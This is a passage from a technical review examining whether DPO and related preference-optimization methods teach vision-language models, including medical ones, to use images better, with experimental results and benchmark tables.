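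The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that training does more than bring out an ability the model already had. On test questions where the original model couldn't identify the right point, training raised accuracy at reading its coordinate from 14.3% to 62.9%, and training on gray canvases produced no such gain. But the original model might have succeeded on many of these questions with more attempts, and Ye and colleagues regard the question of whether training adds ability as open.

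DPO isn't bound by the original model's samples in the same way, since somebody else can write the preferred answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that it still can't make the model give an answer that the reference model would never give, because $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the answer's probability stays at zero. They add that the gradient vanishes for such answers. Neither point applies strictly to a real model, which gives every token some probability above zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward difference of 1.38 raises an answer from odds of one in a million to even odds. That difference corresponds to a judge who prefers the answer 80% of the time. The gradient also doesn't vanish at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical and the weight $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is one half for every pair.

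A preferred answer from outside the model can't supply visual evidence that the model lacks. A radiologist could write "nodule" as the preferred answer for an X-ray whose visual tokens contain no trace of one, and DPO could make that answer likely. If the encoder and projector are frozen, the model could learn to recognize that X-ray by its other features and repeat the answer. But if a nodule is also missing from the tokens of a new X-ray, the model could only guess from how common nodules are in patients whose X-rays look similar.

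## Preference pairs that can be ranked without the image

For preference training to teach a model to use an image, the image must help distinguish the better answer from the worse one. In many datasets it hardly helps. Suppose the preferred description of the junction is "The traffic light is red and two cars are waiting", and the rejected one adds "while a man walks his dog nearby, giving the scene a lively feel". Someone who has never seen the photograph would probably pick the first, because the dog and the lively feel sound invented. A model can learn from the text alone to prefer answers without such details, which lowers the DPO loss on every pair of this kind.

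In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how well such rules work. They turned InternVL2-8B into a reward model and trained it separately on three preference datasets. They repeated this with the images removed from both training and testing. The table shows the percentage of new pairs from the same dataset that each version ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

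| Dataset | With images | Without images | Training pairs in which the preferred answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% | 59.8% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% | 31.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% | 67.8% |

Without the images, the models kept at least 95% of their accuracy above chance. Length explains some of this. The preferred answer is the longer one in about two thirds of RLHF-V pairs and the shorter one in about two thirds of POVID pairs. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the image-free models lost only a little accuracy. POVID creates its rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into correct ones. These often describe things the question didn't ask about, so they are easy to spot from the text alone.

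These rules don't transfer well. The models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from their own dataset but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Their accuracy was 39.5 points lower on pairs that the image-free models got wrong than on the rest. So even with the images available, they had mostly learned text rules.

Reward models use the same kind of loss as DPO, so a model trained with DPO could easily learn these rules too. Once it has, it learns less from the image. Each pair's weight in the DPO gradient, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, starts at 0.5. If the model learns from wording alone to give the preferred answer an implicit reward 3 higher than the other answer's, the weight falls to about 0.05. The pair then has about a tenth of its original influence on everything the model could learn from it, including how to use the image.

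One remedy is to give more weight to pairs that are hard to rank. *DA-DPO* (2026) attributes overfitting in multimodal preference training to imbalanced data and uses pretrained models to estimate each pair's difficulty. Li and colleagues train an image-free reward model alongside the main one and emphasize the pairs it gets wrong. This raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

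### DPO with the images removed

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Bunny-3B on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, once with the images and once without them. They compared the two versions on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions about images on a scale of 0 to 6. The original model scored 2.11, and ordinary DPO raised this to 2.28. DPO without images did about as well, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues call this an unconditional preference, because the model has learned to prefer one answer to another regardless of the image.

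For these pairs and this loss, the training images made no measurable difference on the benchmark. Adding more pairs didn't help ordinary DPO either. This can happen because the loss doesn't distinguish between preferences that come from the image and those that come from the text.

But the gain from ordinary DPO was so small that the comparison could easily have failed to detect a real contribution from the images. MMHalBench has only 96 questions, so a rise of 0.17 in the average is about 16 points out of a possible 576. The two trained models may also have reached similar scores by learning different things. Both had the images when they answered the benchmark's questions, so the result doesn't show that either model ignored them.

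The experiment doesn't rule out using preference optimization to teach a model to use images. Ordinary DPO can require visual learning if the pairs can't be ranked without the images. Suppose every question in a dataset asks for the color of a traffic light, and the preferred answer is "red" for half the photographs and "green" for the other half. Without the photographs, a model can do no better than favor neither answer, which leaves its average loss at $\log 2$, where it started, so it has to use the photographs to lower the loss.

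### Contrasting images instead of answers

Wang and colleagues kept the existing pairs and changed the loss. Their method, mDPO, adds a term that holds the preferred answer fixed and contrasts the original image $m$ with a damaged copy $m'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cond}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m', q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m', q)}\right)$$

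The same answer appears on both sides, so making it more likely on every image does not reduce this loss. If the probability of "red" rises from 0.4 to 0.8 on both the original photograph and the damaged one, the two fractions rise equally and the loss stays at $\log 2$.

A second new term, the anchor, discourages the model from making the preferred answer less likely on the original image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m, q)} - \delta\right)$$

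Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0 and added both terms to the ordinary DPO loss. With this loss, Bunny scored 2.96 on MMHalBench, compared with 2.28 after DPO. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.39, compared with 2.14 after DPO and 2.19 before any preference training. Unlike DPO, mDPO also improved as the number of pairs grew.

The two terms work much better together. Adding only the conditional term to DPO raised Bunny's score by 0.22, and adding only the anchor raised it by 0.08, but adding both raised it by 0.68.

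### Recognition or dependence on the image

A model can lower the conditional loss without recognizing anything new in the intact image. Suppose it gives "green" a probability of 0.5 and "red" 0.4 on the intact photograph, and also gives "red" 0.4 on the damaged one. If training only lowers the probability of "red" on the damaged photograph to 0.1, the conditional loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63 at $\beta = 0.1$, but the model still answers "green" to the intact photograph. The other two loss terms push the probability of "red" up on the intact photograph, but the model could reduce all three by learning to say "red" whenever a photograph of a junction looks undamaged.

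Wang and colleagues tried several kinds of rejected image with Bunny, and comparing the results helps show how much of the gain required close attention to the image's content. The last column gives the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench, another benchmark.

| Rejected image | MMHalBench score | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO and anchor only) | 2.36 | 40.3% |
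| An unrelated image | 2.81 | 40.7% |
| A random crop of 20–50% of the original | 2.92 | 33.7% |
| A random crop of less than 20% | 2.96 | 27.0% |

A model needs only the gist of a picture to tell a street junction from an unrelated image. That contrast was enough for three quarters of the conditional term's gain on MMHalBench, but it didn't reduce hallucinated objects. The small crops did, possibly by teaching Bunny to check for individual objects. But Bunny's coverage on AMBER also fell, so the crops may only have made it more cautious.

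The results by question type suggest that mDPO mostly made Bunny depend more on the image. About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench came from questions with a false premise, such as asking for the color of a traffic light in a photograph without one. The score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17, and the score on counting rose from 2.50 to 3.50. But the score on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 for the original model to 3.25 after DPO and 3.08 after mDPO. There are only 12 questions of each type, so the small differences mean little. Still, there's no sign that contrasting intact and cropped images made Bunny better at recognizing an object's attributes.

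The way an image is damaged determines what a model can learn from comparing it with the original. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) gives cropping and rotation as examples of such damage. But a rotated photograph of a red light still shows a red light, so a model that learns to give "red" a lower probability for the rotated version has learned something wrong about color.

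Feng and colleagues make several copies of the image, each with the same amount masked at random. They keep the copy that least resembles the original according to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. This is more likely to remove something important than a single random mask. But CLIP compares whole images, so the method may keep a copy that masks the cars when the question is about the much smaller traffic light.

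Wu and colleagues target the objects mentioned in the question and answer. A detector locates them, and an image generator deletes 30% of them or replaces them with plausible alternatives. Deleting the traffic light should teach the model to answer "red" only when a light is present, but teaching it to tell red from green would take a copy of the photograph in which the light has changed color. Editing may also leave visible traces, which the model could learn to detect instead of the change in content. The full method cut hallucinations on Object HalBench by 85.9%, but it also contrasts questions and answers, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the edited images.

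Relying more on the image isn't always better, because an image can be misleading. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) applied ordinary DPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 1,834 pairs about conflicting evidence, and tested the model on questions where image and text disagreed. Before training, the model strongly favored the text in one order of presentation and the image in the other. DPO made it follow misleading images less often overall. However, it only slightly weakened the preference for the image in one order, and it strengthened the preference for the text in the other. So DPO can change how much a model relies on an image without making it better at judging when to rely on it.

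### Pairs built from a model's own perceptual failures

Another approach has the model produce both better and worse answers by changing what it can see. Zhang, Li and colleagues designed P²-DPO for cases where a model has captured the key visual evidence but processes it wrongly. These cases are close to what Veikherman and colleagues call utilization failures. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't expect P²-DPO to correct errors where the encoder missed the evidence or pretraining didn't teach the necessary knowledge.

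As the previous section described, one kind of pair contrasts an answer written with an enlarged crop and an answer written with that region partly erased. Since the model's own attention determines the crop, this works only if the model already attends to roughly the right place. The other kind contrasts answers to a clean and a noisy image. To sharpen that contrast, the method chooses each next word of the preferred answer from the scores

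$$(1 + \lambda)\, s_{\mathrm{clean}} - \lambda\, s_{\mathrm{noisy}}$$

where $s$ is the score that the model gives a word with each version of the image. Words that depend on the clean image therefore become more likely. The method then discards pairs with disfluent answers, as well as those in which the original model's probabilities for the two answers are too close or too far apart.

P²-DPO also has an image contrast of its own, called the calibration loss. It makes the preferred answer more likely when the model has the crop, relative to when the region is partly erased. The images and questions come from RLHF-V, but the method doesn't use that dataset's human preferences. The table compares it with DPO trained on those preferences. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model confirms.)

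| Model | Training | POPE, F1 | HallusionBench, accuracy | MMHalBench, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 85.1 | 48.2% | 1.97 |
| | DPO | 86.4 | 51.3% | 2.08 |
| | P²-DPO | 87.4 | 55.6% | 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 86.9 | 61.0% | 3.47 |
| | DPO | 87.2 | 62.6% | 3.63 |
| | P²-DPO | 88.2 | 65.2% | 3.94 |

On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gains were under one point on POPE and HallusionBench, and ordinary DPO did slightly better on the latter.

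The ablations on LLaVA suggest that the two kinds of pair complement each other. The POPE score fell to 85.8 without the crop pairs and to 85.3, almost the original model's level, without the noise pairs. Removing only the calibration loss lowered the score to 86.2, so the image contrast also contributed.

Nam and Jeong's method, ViPSy, finds out what is in the image in a more elaborate way. LLaVA-1.5 writes eight captions of a photograph, and an image generator draws a new picture from each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each picture with the original, lists the objects they have in common, and combines the lists into one visual cue. If a caption mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph, the generator may well draw one, but the dog shouldn't appear in the cue because the original doesn't contain it.

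LLaVA then writes eight descriptions using both the photograph and the cue, and the larger model picks the most and least accurate as the preferred and rejected answers. In one pair, the preferred description correctly puts a bicycle on the left, while the rejected one puts it on the right and mentions a second bicycle that isn't there. DPO trains LLaVA on about 7,000 such pairs with the photograph but without the cue, so LLaVA must learn to describe the photograph accurately without it.

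The cue accounts for only a modest part of the improvement. The table gives averages over two hallucination benchmarks (lower is better) and three general ones (higher is better).

| Pairs used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B | Hallucination | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.24 | 39.53% |
| LLaVA's own descriptions, no cue | 7.14 | 42.50% |
| Own descriptions, cue from crops | 4.76 | 42.43% |
| Own descriptions, cue from generated pictures | 3.72 | 43.47% |
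| Larger models' descriptions, cue from generated pictures | 11.22–16.00 | 41.07–42.07% |

Ranking LLaVA's own descriptions without a cue achieved 84% of the reduction in hallucination and about three quarters of the gain in general accuracy. Having LLaVA write the descriptions itself also mattered a great deal. The effect was much smaller with newer models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hallucination average fell from 9.48 to 8.16 and general accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.1%.

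Both methods remove some obvious text clues by having the same model write both answers. But even when a judge uses the image to rank two descriptions, a model might be able to learn the ranking without it. ViPSy's rejected descriptions often contain extra, unsupported details, and a model might recognize many of those from the text alone. The main ablations for the two methods don't include training without the images, which would show how much of each gain depends on them.

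### Reinforcement learning with the images withheld

Ye and colleagues did make this comparison for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in the gray-canvas experiments from the previous section. The share of the gain on real test images that remained depended on the training data and the skill. In the table, a "marked" point has an arrow beside it, a "named" point is identified only by its label, and a "described" point is identified only by a property, such as being the lowest. In all three cases, the model has to give a coordinate.

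| Training data and model | Test | Gain after training with images | Gain after training with gray canvases | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry problems, 3B | Geometry problems | 23.8 points | 12.5 points | 52% |
| Geometry problems, 7B | Geometry problems | 24.8 | 19.3 | 78% |
| Geometry problems, 3B | Marked points | 14.3 | 13.8 | 97% |
| Geometry problems, 3B | Named points | 1.8 | −2.8 | None |
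| Varied visual questions, 3B | Described points | 8.5 | 7.0 | 82% |
| Constructed plots, 7B | Marked points | 21.0 | 3.0 | 14% |
| Constructed plots, 7B | Named points | 28.0 | 6.0 | 21% |
| Constructed plots, 7B | Described points | 31.5 | −4.0 | None |

(The two point-reading results after geometry training count an answer only if the model was right on both versions of a plot. The constructed-plot results are from an early stage of training, after 30 steps.)

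With ordinary training data, nearly all of the improvement at reading a marked point remained without the real training images. Locating a named point hardly improved, even with the real images. One reason the reading improvement remained is that many ordinary questions don't require the image. When Ye and colleagues removed the images from a common training set of varied visual questions, Google's Gemma 3 kept 73% of its accuracy on the open-ended questions.

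On the constructed plots, gray-canvas training had little chance of working, because without the plot the model almost never earned the reward for a correct answer. Its failure therefore doesn't show what happens when a model has the images but can also earn the reward from text.

Ye and colleagues tested that separately. They kept the real plots and added an automatically written caption to each prompt, and the model could often work out the answer from the caption. During training, it earned almost the full reward for correct answers, as it had without captions. But its accuracy on described points when given only the plot rose by 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 after training without captions. The text shortcut cut the gain from the same images by nearly two thirds. This is better evidence that shortcuts do harm than Bunny's similar scores with and without images, though it comes from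 GRPO and not DPO.

Only some of the training examples need to require the image. When Ye and colleagues trained on one third constructed plots and two thirds ordinary questions, accuracy on described points rose by 27.5 points, compared with 33.0 for constructed plots alone. Training only on ordinary questions produced no gain. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same with the mixture, at 51.9%, but fell to 41.9% with constructed plots alone.

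## Preference optimization on medical images

On the constructed plots, a model learned to use images because it could hardly earn the reward without them. Many medical questions are also hard to answer without the image. "The opacity is in the left lung" and "the opacity is in the right lung" sound about equally plausible, and only the X-ray shows which is true. Medical images are therefore good for testing whether preference pairs can correct perceptual errors, provided we can tell which errors are perceptual.

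### Sorting errors by a model's written reasoning

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial models on diagnosing 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI images. Board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. These scores are out of date because developers have released much stronger models since the tests in August 2025, but the paper's classification of errors is still useful.

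Datta and colleagues' classification of errors has three main categories, based on the reasoning the models wrote before giving a diagnosis. In a perceptual error, the model misses a visible finding, reports one that isn't there or puts it in the wrong place. In an interpretive error, it describes a finding correctly but draws the wrong conclusion or settles on a diagnosis too early. In a communication error, the diagnosis contradicts the model's own description. For example, GPT-5 described the signs of overinflated lungs on a chest X-ray and then called the X-ray normal. In another case, it missed a swelling where the ureter enters the bladder, reported cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Datta and colleagues don't give the share of errors in each category.

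Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, do give shares. Their benchmark, Neural-MedBench, has 200 tasks based on 120 neurology cases, with brain scans and written patient histories. Two neurologists labeled 100 randomly chosen wrong answers:

| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | The model described the features correctly but drew the wrong conclusion | 51% |
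| Perceptual failure | The model missed or misread a visual feature | 27% |
| Visual hallucination | The model reported a finding that wasn't there | 13% |
| Knowledge gap | The model lacked a medical fact | 9% |

Jing and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. Datta and colleagues would also count the hallucinations as perceptual errors, which raises the perceptual share to 40% and narrows the margin. With only 100 answers, the 51% share for reasoning could easily be off by ten points. The benchmark's design also favors reasoning failures, since its makers selected complex cases and only a quarter of the tasks require the model to recognize a lesion.

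If the labels were accurate, about half of these errors would resemble a radiologist's decision errors, and preference optimization would be an obvious remedy. But the neurologists had only the model's written reasoning, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than eye tracking, which records where a radiologist looked regardless of what the radiologist says, or probes, which read the model's vectors directly. The neurologists' close agreement on the labels (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) shows only that they interpreted the text in the same way.

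The labels can be wrong in both directions. A model may mention the right lesion because the patient's history suggests it, so an apparent reasoning failure may actually be a failure to detect anything in the scan. This risk is real because *Beyond Surface Features*, by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, describes medical models as prioritizing textual knowledge over visual evidence. A model may also have represented a lesion that its text never mentions. Veikherman and colleagues' probes detected unused evidence in most of LLaVA's errors about everyday objects, and anyone reading only the wrong answers would probably have called those errors perceptual. Datta and colleagues describe their own patterns as observed tendencies, not established mechanisms.

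### Nine variants of DPO compared with fine-tuning

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, trained two open medical models of about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, with nine variants of DPO. For each model, they used the same 10,000 instructions from its original training data for SFT and for building preference pairs, and they tuned the learning rates for SFT and DPO separately. The SFT version therefore shows how much a model gains from further training on correct answers alone.

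Five of the variants contrast two answers. In the simplest, Text-Hallu, the preferred answer is correct and the rejected answer is a copy with errors inserted by GPT-4o. Two variants contrast the original image with a noisy one. The remaining two contrast both answers and images. They are mDPO and a medical method from *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) that adds noise only to the medically relevant region.

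The table gives accuracy on questions about radiology and pathology images, averaged over three datasets with 8,231 questions in total.

| Training | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 49.1% |
| SFT | 41.0% | 51.9% |
| Nine DPO variants | 39.0–42.0% | 49.6–53.2% |

Every variant improved on the original model, but so did SFT. In 18 comparisons, DPO beat SFT seven times, tied once and lost ten times, and its largest lead was 1.3 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit may come from additional training rather than preferences. More DPO didn't help LLaVA-Med. After five passes through the data instead of three, its accuracy was between 33% and 39% with the nine variants, compared with 42% after SFT.

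The models also wrote reports on 1,031 chest X-rays and captions for 164 medical images from AMBOSS, a service that helps doctors prepare for exams. GPT-4o compared each text with individual statements from an expert's version. The completeness score measures how many of those statements the model's text supports, and the contradiction score measures how many it contradicts. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

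Contrasting clean and noisy images cut LLaVA-Med's contradiction score for captions from 19.6 to 9.4, but completeness also fell, from 9.1 to 8.2. Greater caution alone would produce the same pattern, but it can't explain the results for Text-Hallu, which lowered contradiction to 13.9 and raised completeness to 12.2. However, Text-Hallu also lowered the completeness of chest X-ray reports from 15.8 to 11.0 and slightly increased their contradictions. No variant was consistently best, and Kim and colleagues note that many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

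### Severe and minor misreadings

Two reviewers then examined 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They called a misreading severe if it could seriously compromise the diagnosis, and minor if it didn't substantially alter the clinical meaning.

| Version | Captions, severe | Captions, minor | Captions, none | Reports, severe | Reports, minor | Reports, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
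| Original | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 82.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| SFT | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| Text-Hallu | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% | 5.0% |

(The report figures for MMedPO and Text-Hallu add up to only 97.5% in the original.)

With Text-Hallu, 13 fewer of the 40 captions had a severe misreading, nine more had a minor one, and four more had none. Kim and colleagues describe this as shifting errors from severe to minor without resolving the underlying problem, which is fair, since 80% of the captions still misread the image in some way. But making misreadings less severe is an improvement, and SFT didn't achieve it. The difference between Text-Hallu and SFT is large enough that it's unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 40 captions. It's the best evidence in the study that rejected answers contribute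 something that correct answers alone don't.

Some of the improvement may come from vaguer wording, since a vague statement is less likely to be badly wrong. The reviewers found 9 cases in which the original model was too vague about location, such as writing "right lung" for "right lower lobe". They found 22 such cases with Text-Hallu and 24 with the SFT version. Yet 77.5% of the SFT version's reports still had severe misreadings, so vagueness can't explain the whole reduction.

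The types of error in the captions also changed. The original model named the wrong imaging method in 11 of the 40 captions, for instance by calling a microscope slide a clinical photograph. After Text-Hallu, it did so in 5, but cases where it named the wrong body part rose from 6 to 11.

The reviewers, a doctor of rehabilitation medicine and a medical student, compared each text with a reference description. They agreed closely on a sample of 30 texts, so their ratings are probably consistent. But "image misunderstanding" in this study means only that the text was wrong about the image. The model may have lacked the evidence, or may have represented it but written something else.

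### Pairs that differ in one visual attribute

Kim and colleagues next built preference pairs around the mistakes they had found. They searched the training answers for words that named an imaging method, a side or position, a body part or a precise location. GPT-4o then changed only one such word in an answer, for example from "right" to "left", and kept the same length and tone. This makes a pair harder to rank by style, although a model could still learn that some findings are more common in one place than another.

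They trained LLaVA-Med on 10,000 of these pairs with the standard DPO loss. The table compares the resulting model with the earlier methods, overall and on questions that contain each kind of word.

| Questions | No further training | SFT | Best earlier DPO variant in each row | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.7% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Imaging method | 49.8% | 56.2% | 63.6% | 69.4% |
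| Side or position | 26.6% | 30.2% | 32.9% | 35.9% |
| Body part | 40.3% | 43.2% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Precise location | 10.0% | 14.2% | 14.9% | 20.8% |

The gain on side or position is the least certain, because 3.0 points on 522 questions is only about 16 answers. The overall gain is more convincing, because Text-Hallu reached only 41.3% with the same loss, the same number of pairs, and rejected answers also written by GPT-4o. So the earlier variants' weak results were at least partly due to their pairs and not to DPO itself.

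Kim and colleagues also tried a loss that contrasts each image with a similar one that differs in the chosen attribute, such as a lesion on the other side. This produced 45.6%, and contrasting both images and answers produced 45.4%. Contrasting the images added no measurable improvement when the answers already differed in a visual detail.

The model became better at naming the imaging method, the side and the body part, which are all basic visual facts. These results count against the claim that preference optimization can't correct perceptual errors, if "perceptual" refers to what the answers get wrong. It's much less clear that the model now extracts more information from the images.

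Kim and colleagues didn't probe the encoder's vectors for the side of a lesion before and after DPO, which would have helped show whether training improved the representation or the model's readout of it. They also don't state which parts of the models they trained, so we can't rule out a change in the encoder. For imaging methods, a better readout seems more likely, because a microscope slide looks so different from a CT scan that LLaVA-Med's encoder almost certainly represented the difference before DPO. For the side of a small lesion, either explanation is plausible.

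A third possibility is that some of the gain comes from learning how to phrase answers rather than from reading the images better. The pairs taught the model to prefer "right lower lobe" to "lung", so it may score better on precise locations because it has learned how much detail to give. The researchers also used the same keyword lists to build the training pairs and to select the four groups of test questions, which favors vocabulary the model had practiced. Testing the trained model with blank images would show how much of the improvement depends on the images.

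The comparison also lacks a model trained with SFT on the correct answers from the targeted pairs. The SFT model in the table was trained on the general instruction set, so some of its 4.5-point deficit may come from the choice of examples rather than the absence of rejected answers.

### Better chest X-ray reports from a frozen encoder

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect on X-ray reports. They state that they froze the image encoder and trained the language model. Their main model, CheXagent, wrote four reports on each of 80,000 chest X-ray examinations. They scored each report automatically against the radiologist's, then used the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. They tried two scores: GREEN, which uses a language model to judge clinical accuracy, and BERTScore, a general measure of how similar two texts are.

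They evaluated the trained models with CheXbert, a program that checks whether a report mentions each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs. They report agreement with the radiologists as an F1 score, and the second column averages four versions of this score. The third column averages accuracy on six other chest X-ray tasks, including identifying diseases and answering questions.

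| Model | Findings in reports, F1 | Six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 47.9 | 76.0% |
| After DPO, pairs ranked by GREEN | 51.4 | 76.0% |
| After DPO, pairs ranked by BERTScore | 53.7 | 76.0% |
| CheXagent-2 | 55.1 | 82.2% |
| After DPO, pairs ranked by GREEN | 56.4 | 82.2% |
| After DPO, pairs ranked by BERTScore | 55.0 | 82.2% |

Hein and colleagues included the six other tasks to check that the training did no harm, but the tasks also test the hypothesis about perception. If CheXagent had become generally better at recognizing diseases in X-rays, it should have become better at identifying them when asked directly. With pairs ranked by BERTScore, its accuracy stayed at 62.8% for single diseases and fell from 69.0% to 68.4% for multiple ones. This suggests that DPO mostly changed what the model wrote in its reports. The test isn't decisive, because the other tasks used different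 datasets and prompts, and a visual skill learned while writing reports may not transfer to them.

The higher F1 score could also come partly from a shift in criterion. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correctly reported findings, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients have fluid around the lungs. A cautious model reports 8 of them correctly and raises 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.53. A more willing model reports 14 correctly and raises 9 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.65. Yet $d'$ is about 1.7 for both, so the second model is hardly any better at telling the patients apart.

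When the researchers chose training settings by GREEN alone, DPO increased the average length of CheXagent's reports from 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition. They then chose settings by a corrected score. If a report was longer than the radiologist's, they divided its GREEN score by the ratio of the two lengths. With this correction, the average fell to 69 words.

The way CheXagent was tested may explain another part of its gain. It picked each next word at random according to its probabilities, so it sometimes wrote a finding to which it gave a low probability. DPO can reduce these errors just by concentrating probability on the answers that were already most likely. CheXagent-2 always wrote the most probable next word, so it had no such errors to remove, and its gains were much smaller. The two models differ in many other ways, including size and starting accuracy, but this contrast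 is what we would expect if CheXagent improved partly because DPO changed how it selected among possible answers.

### Rewarding only the words that matter

In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained two more recent models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and also examined attention. They froze the encoder and projector and put low-rank adapters on the language model, so training did not change the visual tokens for a given image.

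The FIRE-MPO paper argues that ordinary DPO spreads its reward over the whole answer when only a few words determine whether it's medically correct. To test this, the paper compares versions of a model trained with DPO, MMedPO, and its own method, FIRE-MPO, measuring how much each method raised the probability of the words in the same correct X-ray reports. DPO produced the largest increase on medical words in 14% of reports, MMedPO in 27%, and FIRE-MPO in 59%. If the methods were equivalent, each would lead in about a third. The test only ranks the three methods, so it doesn't measure what share of DPO's reward goes to medical words.

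FIRE-MPO builds each preference pair by correcting only the wrong medical phrase in the model's own answer, or by inserting a plausible error if the answer was right. The loss counts only the words that differ between the two answers. A penalty keeps the rest of the text close to the original model's, and without it HuatuoGPT-Vision's report score fell from 80.7 to 58.4. In the table, closed questions offer a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. The last column is the GREEN score for chest X-ray reports.

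| Model | Training | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | None | 70.3% | 47.5% | 68.6% | 40.5% | 71.6 |
| | DPO | 79.4% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 39.5% | 71.7 |
| | FIRE-MPO | 81.3% | 61.3% | 71.3% | 45.3% | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 76.6% | 56.2% | 64.8% | 40.0% | 72.2 |
| | DPO | 82.4% | 50.8% | 67.4% | 38.9% | 71.1 |
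| | FIRE-MPO | 81.3% | 60.3% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 76.2 |

Ordinary DPO improved accuracy on closed questions in all four comparisons, but on open questions in only one. Correcting a bias toward one of the options can improve a model's accuracy on closed questions, but it helps less when the model has to name a finding itself. FIRE-MPO improved every score over the original model. Because the visual tokens hadn't changed, the language model must have used them better or become better at guessing.

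The attention measurements suggest that FIRE-MPO helped the models make better use of the visual information they already had. In the original models, attention to the region in question declined in the later layers, and ordinary DPO left this pattern much as it was. After FIRE-MPO, more attention remained on that region. The method's more precise preference pairs and loss seem to have improved this form of search without any change to the encoder.

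FIRE-MPO also includes an odd image contrast, which adds noise to the lesion and trains the model to prefer the wrong answer to the right one. This is meant to discourage correct guesses made without evidence, but when the lesion is obscured, the model should have no confidence in either answer. Removing this contrast lowered HuatuoGPT-Vision's average over the three datasets only slightly, from 69.7 to 69.3. In both this study and that of Kim and colleagues, an image contrast added little or nothing once the answers differed in a medically important detail.

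Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of the same datasets, and they didn't compare FIRE-MPO with SFT on the same corrected answers. SFT matched most of the DPO variants in the larger benchmark, so it might account for much of the improvement here too.

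## What changes inside the model after training

The medical experiments compared models' answers before and after training, so they couldn't show what had changed inside the models. Song and colleagues trained whole models with DPO or SFT, then took out the vision encoders and tested them on purely visual tasks. The encoders from the DPO models did better than those from the SFT models, which is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis that preference optimization leaves perception unchanged.

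### Encoders tested without their language models

Song and colleagues joined SigLIP2 encoders to Qwen2.5 language models, using several sizes of each. They first trained only the projector, then every parameter on 3.2 million examples. Next, they trained one copy of each model with DPO on 20,000 preference pairs and another with SFT on only the preferred answers from those pairs. Both copies trained on the same images and questions, with every parameter trainable.

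They then detached the encoder and projector, froze them, and trained a linear probe on the projector's output, which the language model would have received as visual tokens. The probe's task was to name the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labeled images. With one of the mid-sized encoders and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the probe was right 48.5% of the time after SFT and 50.5% after DPO. With a slightly larger encoder and a 3-billion-parameter language model, the gap was 1.8 points. The probe didn't use the language model, so these gaps came from differences in the visual tokens rather than in how the language model read them.

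In a second test, a small network had to label every patch of an image with the kind of object or surface it showed. DPO beat SFT with all six encoders, by about one point for a CLIP encoder.

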